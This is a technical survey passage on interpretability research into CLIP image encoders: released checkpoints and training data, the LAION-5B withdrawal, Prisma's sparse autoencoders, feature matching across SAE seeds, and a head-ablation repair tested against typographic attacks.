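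The repair helps language models that use an image encoder much less than it helps zero-shot classification. These models usually receive the patch tokens, which still contain the text if the repair changes only the class token. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' whole output to zero and tested the models with questions about images containing misleading text. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 58.2% to 58.5% for InternVL3.5-8B.

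Even these small gains are weak evidence about the selected heads. In the label-free study's test on Gemma 3 12B, turning off random heads from the same layers worked as well as turning off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, accuracy was 46.9% with the selected heads off, 46.0% with random heads off, and 46.7% for the unmodified system.

Liu and colleagues' repair changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.6 points on questions about images without misleading text. This does not show that the systems can still read documents. The gate is unlikely to preserve this ability, because it switches the heads off when they respond unusually strongly, as they would to a page of text.

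## Released checkpoints as shared material for interpretability research

Anyone can download the released checkpoints, so different groups could use the same models to test their defences against typographic attacks. Most results on CLIP's heads, neurons and features come from a few of these checkpoints. Researchers can find out more about a checkpoint if its developers also released the training code and data.

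### From OpenAI's weights to open training data

OpenAI released the CLIP models in stages. In January 2021 it published a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. In March, along with the study of multimodal neurons, it released RN50x4 and RN101 to support research of this kind. It had not yet decided whether to release larger versions, and hoped that work on the smaller ones would inform the decision. ViT-L/14 followed in January 2022.

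OpenAI's *Microscope* website started with visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models that interpretability researchers often study. In March 2021 OpenAI added feature visualisations, dataset examples and text visualisations for every neuron in RN50x4. A reader could therefore look up the Spider-Man neuron and judge its label without running the model, though testing the neuron on new images still requires the weights.

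OpenAI has not released its 400 million training pairs. LAION, a German non-profit, built public alternatives that contain captions and links to images. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained models on up to two billion of these pairs with the open-source OpenCLIP software, then released all the models and their evaluation code. Their ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as OpenAI's and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.2%, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's). But it was better at finding the COCO image that matches a caption, ranking it in the top five 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's model.

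The two families also improve at different rates. Cherti and colleagues fitted the error $E$ as a power of the training compute $C$:

$$E = \beta\,C^{\alpha}$$

On ImageNet, the scaling exponent $\alpha$ was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP, so ten times the compute reduces the error by 31% and 22%, respectively. On COCO retrieval, OpenCLIP improved faster, with a reduction of 17% compared with 11% for OpenAI's models. The researchers attribute these differences to the training data, because the architectures are identical and changing the batch size altered results by only 0.2 to 0.5%. Confirming this explanation would require training new models on OpenAI's private data.

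The table lists what the developers of the main model families released. DataComp is a public dataset of 1.4 billion image-text pairs selected from a larger collection.

| Models | Released with the weights | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | Code for running the models | Private |
| OpenCLIP on LAION | Training code | Public links |
| OpenCLIP on DataComp | Training code | Public links |
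| MetaCLIP | Code for selecting the data | Not released |
| SigLIP 2 | Code for running the models | Private |

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) also released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

### What each kind of openness allows

Researchers need only a model's weights to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, but they have to know which checkpoint was used, because "ViT-B/32" refers only to an architecture. For example, the model that *Sparse CLIP* lists as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is too accurate to be that checkpoint. The architecture may be right, since the SAE added to the model came from the Prisma toolkit, whose released CLIP SAEs are all for a ViT-B/32. The weights may therefore come from another developer.

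With training code and data, researchers can change one factor at a time. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) trained 60 models, pairing five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder on each of two datasets. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance fell once the text encoder exceeded a certain size. Linear probes on the image embeddings did not get worse, so the problem seems to be in matching images with text.

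The larger text encoders also spread the embeddings more evenly through the shared space but left matching images and captions less closely aligned. A difference in geometry between two released models could therefore come from the sizes of their text encoders. Char and colleagues trained on 3 or 12 million pairs, and these effects may differ in models trained on billions.

Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which adds a caption-writing task to the contrastive loss, using the public datasets DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION. Both kinds of model performed best at classification and retrieval when trained on DFN. CLIP did better at low compute and MaMMUT at high compute, so a comparison at a single scale could have favoured either. The same risk applies to studies that compare the interpretability of two kinds of model. The researchers also tuned the batch size, learning rate and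 warm-up for each run, so their models do not strictly differ in only one factor.

Intermediate checkpoints show when a feature appears and whether its meaning changes, as happened with the David Beckham feature in Sparse CLIP. The learning rate schedule affects what these checkpoints can be compared with. When Nezhurina and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, they needed only one run per model size, because a checkpoint saved partway could stand in for a shorter run. When they used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, they trained a separate model for each training length.

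Public training data also lets researchers look for the captions that taught the model a feature. They can run the training images through the encoder, keep those that activate the feature, and read their captions, though this takes a lot of computation for billions of images. Slides by LAION list a nearest-neighbour index, which can quickly find the stored embeddings closest to a query. A feature direction in the shared space could serve as the query.

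Researchers studying OpenAI's models can search only substitutes for the training data. They would also need early checkpoints, which OpenAI has not published, to test whether the neuron for Philadelphia and the Philippines formed early in training, as Goh and colleagues suggested. Even with the original captions, finding image-text pairs that activate a feature doesn't prove that those pairs produced it. Proving that would require retraining the model without them.

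### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, a study by the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside experts had validated. LAION (2023) took its datasets offline, including the older LAION-400M.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher had supplied lists of hashes, short codes that identify a file or link. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed in 2023, so it could find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead already. It also removed entries that its filters marked as suspicious, about 1.1% of the dataset in one version and 3.0% in a stricter one. Users must state their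 affiliation to get access.

The withdrawal of LAION-5B did not change the weights of models that people had already downloaded, so experiments on them could still be repeated. Retraining the models or searching their training captions was harder, because LAION offered no official copy of the data for eight months. Re-LAION-5B contains nothing new, and people who kept the old dataset can use the new one to find and delete the entries that LAION removed. Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 0.3 billion fewer than the original, and the filtering percentages that LAION reports explain only part of the difference.

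Dead links cause a larger loss. When Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded the English part of Re-LAION, about 30% of the links no longer worked, which left 1.4 billion pairs. They found the same share of dead links in DFN. Researchers can use the old hashes to check that an image is still the original, but not to recover one that has disappeared.

Broad comparisons seem to hold up despite these losses. Using Re-LAION, Nezhurina and colleagues again found that OpenAI's data gave better scaling for classification and LAION's for retrieval. This result is less reassuring about a rare feature that depended on a few thousand images, since many of those images may be gone.

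Model weights can also become unavailable. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, praised the improvements but wanted distributors to withdraw "tainted models" that can still generate abuse images. Runway ML removed an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion at about that time. CLIP's encoders don't generate images, so this concern doesn't apply to them in the same way, but research on any hosted checkpoint depends on someone continuing to host it or keeping a copy.

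### Prisma and its released autoencoders

Researchers using shared weights still have to record and change activations, which each model library handles differently. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides one interface for more than 75 image and video transformers. It follows the conventions of TransformerLens, a widely used tool for language models. Users can record activations, ablate components, trace circuits, and train SAEs or transcoders.

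The release also includes more than 80 trained SAEs and transcoders. They cover every layer of two small models, CLIP's ViT-B/32 and the image-only DINO-B, though the transcoders are available only for CLIP. Each SAE turns 768 numbers into 49,152 features. There are versions for the class token, the patches and both. Joseph and colleagues trained them on a single pass through ImageNet, so the SAEs may lack good features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet.

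To test an SAE, they replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measure the cross-entropy loss on ImageNet classes. The share of the loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{model}}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero. The table gives examples for SAEs on CLIP's residual stream, with layers counted from zero.

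| SAE | Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Features ever active | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, TopK | 1 | 96% | 64 | 4.9% | 100.0% |
| Class token, TopK | 11 | 84% | 64 | 98.0% | 103.0% |
| Class token, ReLU | 11 | 65% | 386 | 100.0% | 84.2% |
| Patches, ReLU | 9 | 99% | 855 | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Patches, ReLU | 11 | 99% | 829 | 55.7% | 100.0% |

Some of the perfect scores are uninformative. The class token starts out the same for every image and has changed little by layer 1, so it is easy to reconstruct. The patches after layer 11, the last layer, no longer affect CLIP's embedding, so any reconstruction of them would recover 100% of the loss.

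The loss itself is also hard to interpret. The unmodified CLIP model's loss is 6.762, barely below the ln 1000 ≈ 6.908 that results from guessing among 1,000 classes with equal probability. This is probably because the calculation used the cosines without multiplying them by CLIP's scale of 100. The softmax is then almost flat, and the loss falls below 6.908 by roughly the amount that the right caption's cosine exceeds the average, here about 0.15. A high share of recovered loss therefore means that this average lead survives, but the right caption may no longer rank first.

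This affects one of Joseph and colleagues' main observations, that some reconstructions lower the loss. They suggest this happens because the SAE removes noise. In the table's second row, the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. If the scale was missing, that drop reflects a very small increase in the right caption's lead. Accuracy would be a clearer measure, and it fell slightly in *Sparse CLIP*, a study from outside the Prisma team that used one of the team's SAEs.

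Joseph and colleagues also report that image SAEs need many more active features than language SAEs, about 500 or more per patch in CLIP compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. They note that the totals per input are closer, because CLIP divides an image into only about 50 patches while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens. But someone interpreting one patch still has to read hundreds of features. TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active features leave fewer to read, but some of their features are still polysemantic.

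### Do features carry over between models and training runs?

Researchers who use the same released SAE study the same features, which makes their results easier to repeat, but another SAE or model might not have those features. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues looked directly for common features and found neurons in different vision models, including one of CLIP's ResNets, that respond to similar parts of the same images. Such matches are evidence that different kinds of training can produce similar neurons, though neurons that respond similarly may affect their models' outputs differently.

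*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Thasarathan and colleagues, trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on several vision models at once. Li (2026) points out in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that the shared code aligns the models' concepts by construction. This makes features easier to compare, but independently trained SAEs are a better test of whether the same features would appear without this alignment.

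Li tests this within a single model. SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features if they start from different random numbers, called seeds. Li matches the features of two SAEs one to one so that their directions agree as closely as possible, and then removes a feature and, separately, its match. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output after removing the original feature and $\delta'$ is the change after removing its match, the error is

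$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If both changes have the same size, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.875.

Li trained five SAEs for each row of the table and tested 2,560 pairs per row. The last column gives the share of features whose matches passed in all four other SAEs. Layer numbering starts at one.

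| Encoder and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in every SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matching finds real correspondences. But many features have no counterpart with the same effect. Reconstruction quality doesn't show this, because the five SAEs in each row explained almost the same share of the variance. The number of features also affects the pass rate. In a preliminary test on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features instead of 3,072, only 41% of pairs passed.

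Because a feature in one SAE might correspond to several in another, Li fitted weighted sums of all the features in the other SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the first row and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last.

Features with similar directions can fail because they are active on different patches. Li measures how far two features differ in what they add to the layer with

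$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of these activations. With $c = 0.98$ and $r = 1$, the difference is 0.14 if $\rho = 0.95$ but 0.82 if $\rho = 0.6$.

With a threshold of 0.25, this measure wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each row, and it needs no computation in later layers. However, it can miss a difference that those layers amplify. One pair had a difference of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

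These results come from SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, and they cover SigLIP but no CLIP model. They don't show whether matching features should be given the same name, because more than nine in ten features had no clear match among COCO's object categories. A researcher who publishes a finding about one feature can use Li's test to check whether the finding depends on the seed. Prisma's lists include no repeated runs with different seeds, so its users would have to train a second SAE to run the test.

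### The limits of a shared set of models

Popular CLIP models cover a narrow range of designs. Char and colleagues plotted the encoder sizes of 45 of them, and in most the text encoder is somewhat smaller than the image encoder. Prisma's image-text SAEs cover a single model size, and many of the neuron and transcoder results also come from ViT-B models. Larger models can behave differently, as ViT-H/14 did when the label-free study used blank borders to find typographic heads.

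Methods can also come to depend on details of the models used to develop them. Examples are Ro and colleagues' threshold for global features and the direct-effect methods' reliance on a class token. Success on ten OpenCLIP checkpoints is weaker evidence than success on ten independent tests, because those checkpoints share an architecture and often the same captions. SigLIP would be a more demanding additional test because it uses a different loss and pooling.

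Comparing methods is also difficult because researchers rarely know what the correct explanation is. They know it only for output neurons with known classes, synthetic images and errors they create themselves, such as typographic attacks. Small models are easier to analyse completely, and Prisma includes image transformers with one to four layers, one of them with 50 training checkpoints. But these models classify ImageNet images with only 11–33% accuracy, and they can't be used to test explanations of similarity scores because they have no text encoder.

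If a company doesn't disclose the image encoder in its commercial system, outside researchers also can't ablate the encoder's heads or check whether it resembles a released checkpoint. They can test whether written words in an image mislead the whole system, but a failure could come from the encoder, the language model or the connection between them. Even when a developer names a public encoder, further training may have changed its weights, so findings about the released version need checking on the version in use.
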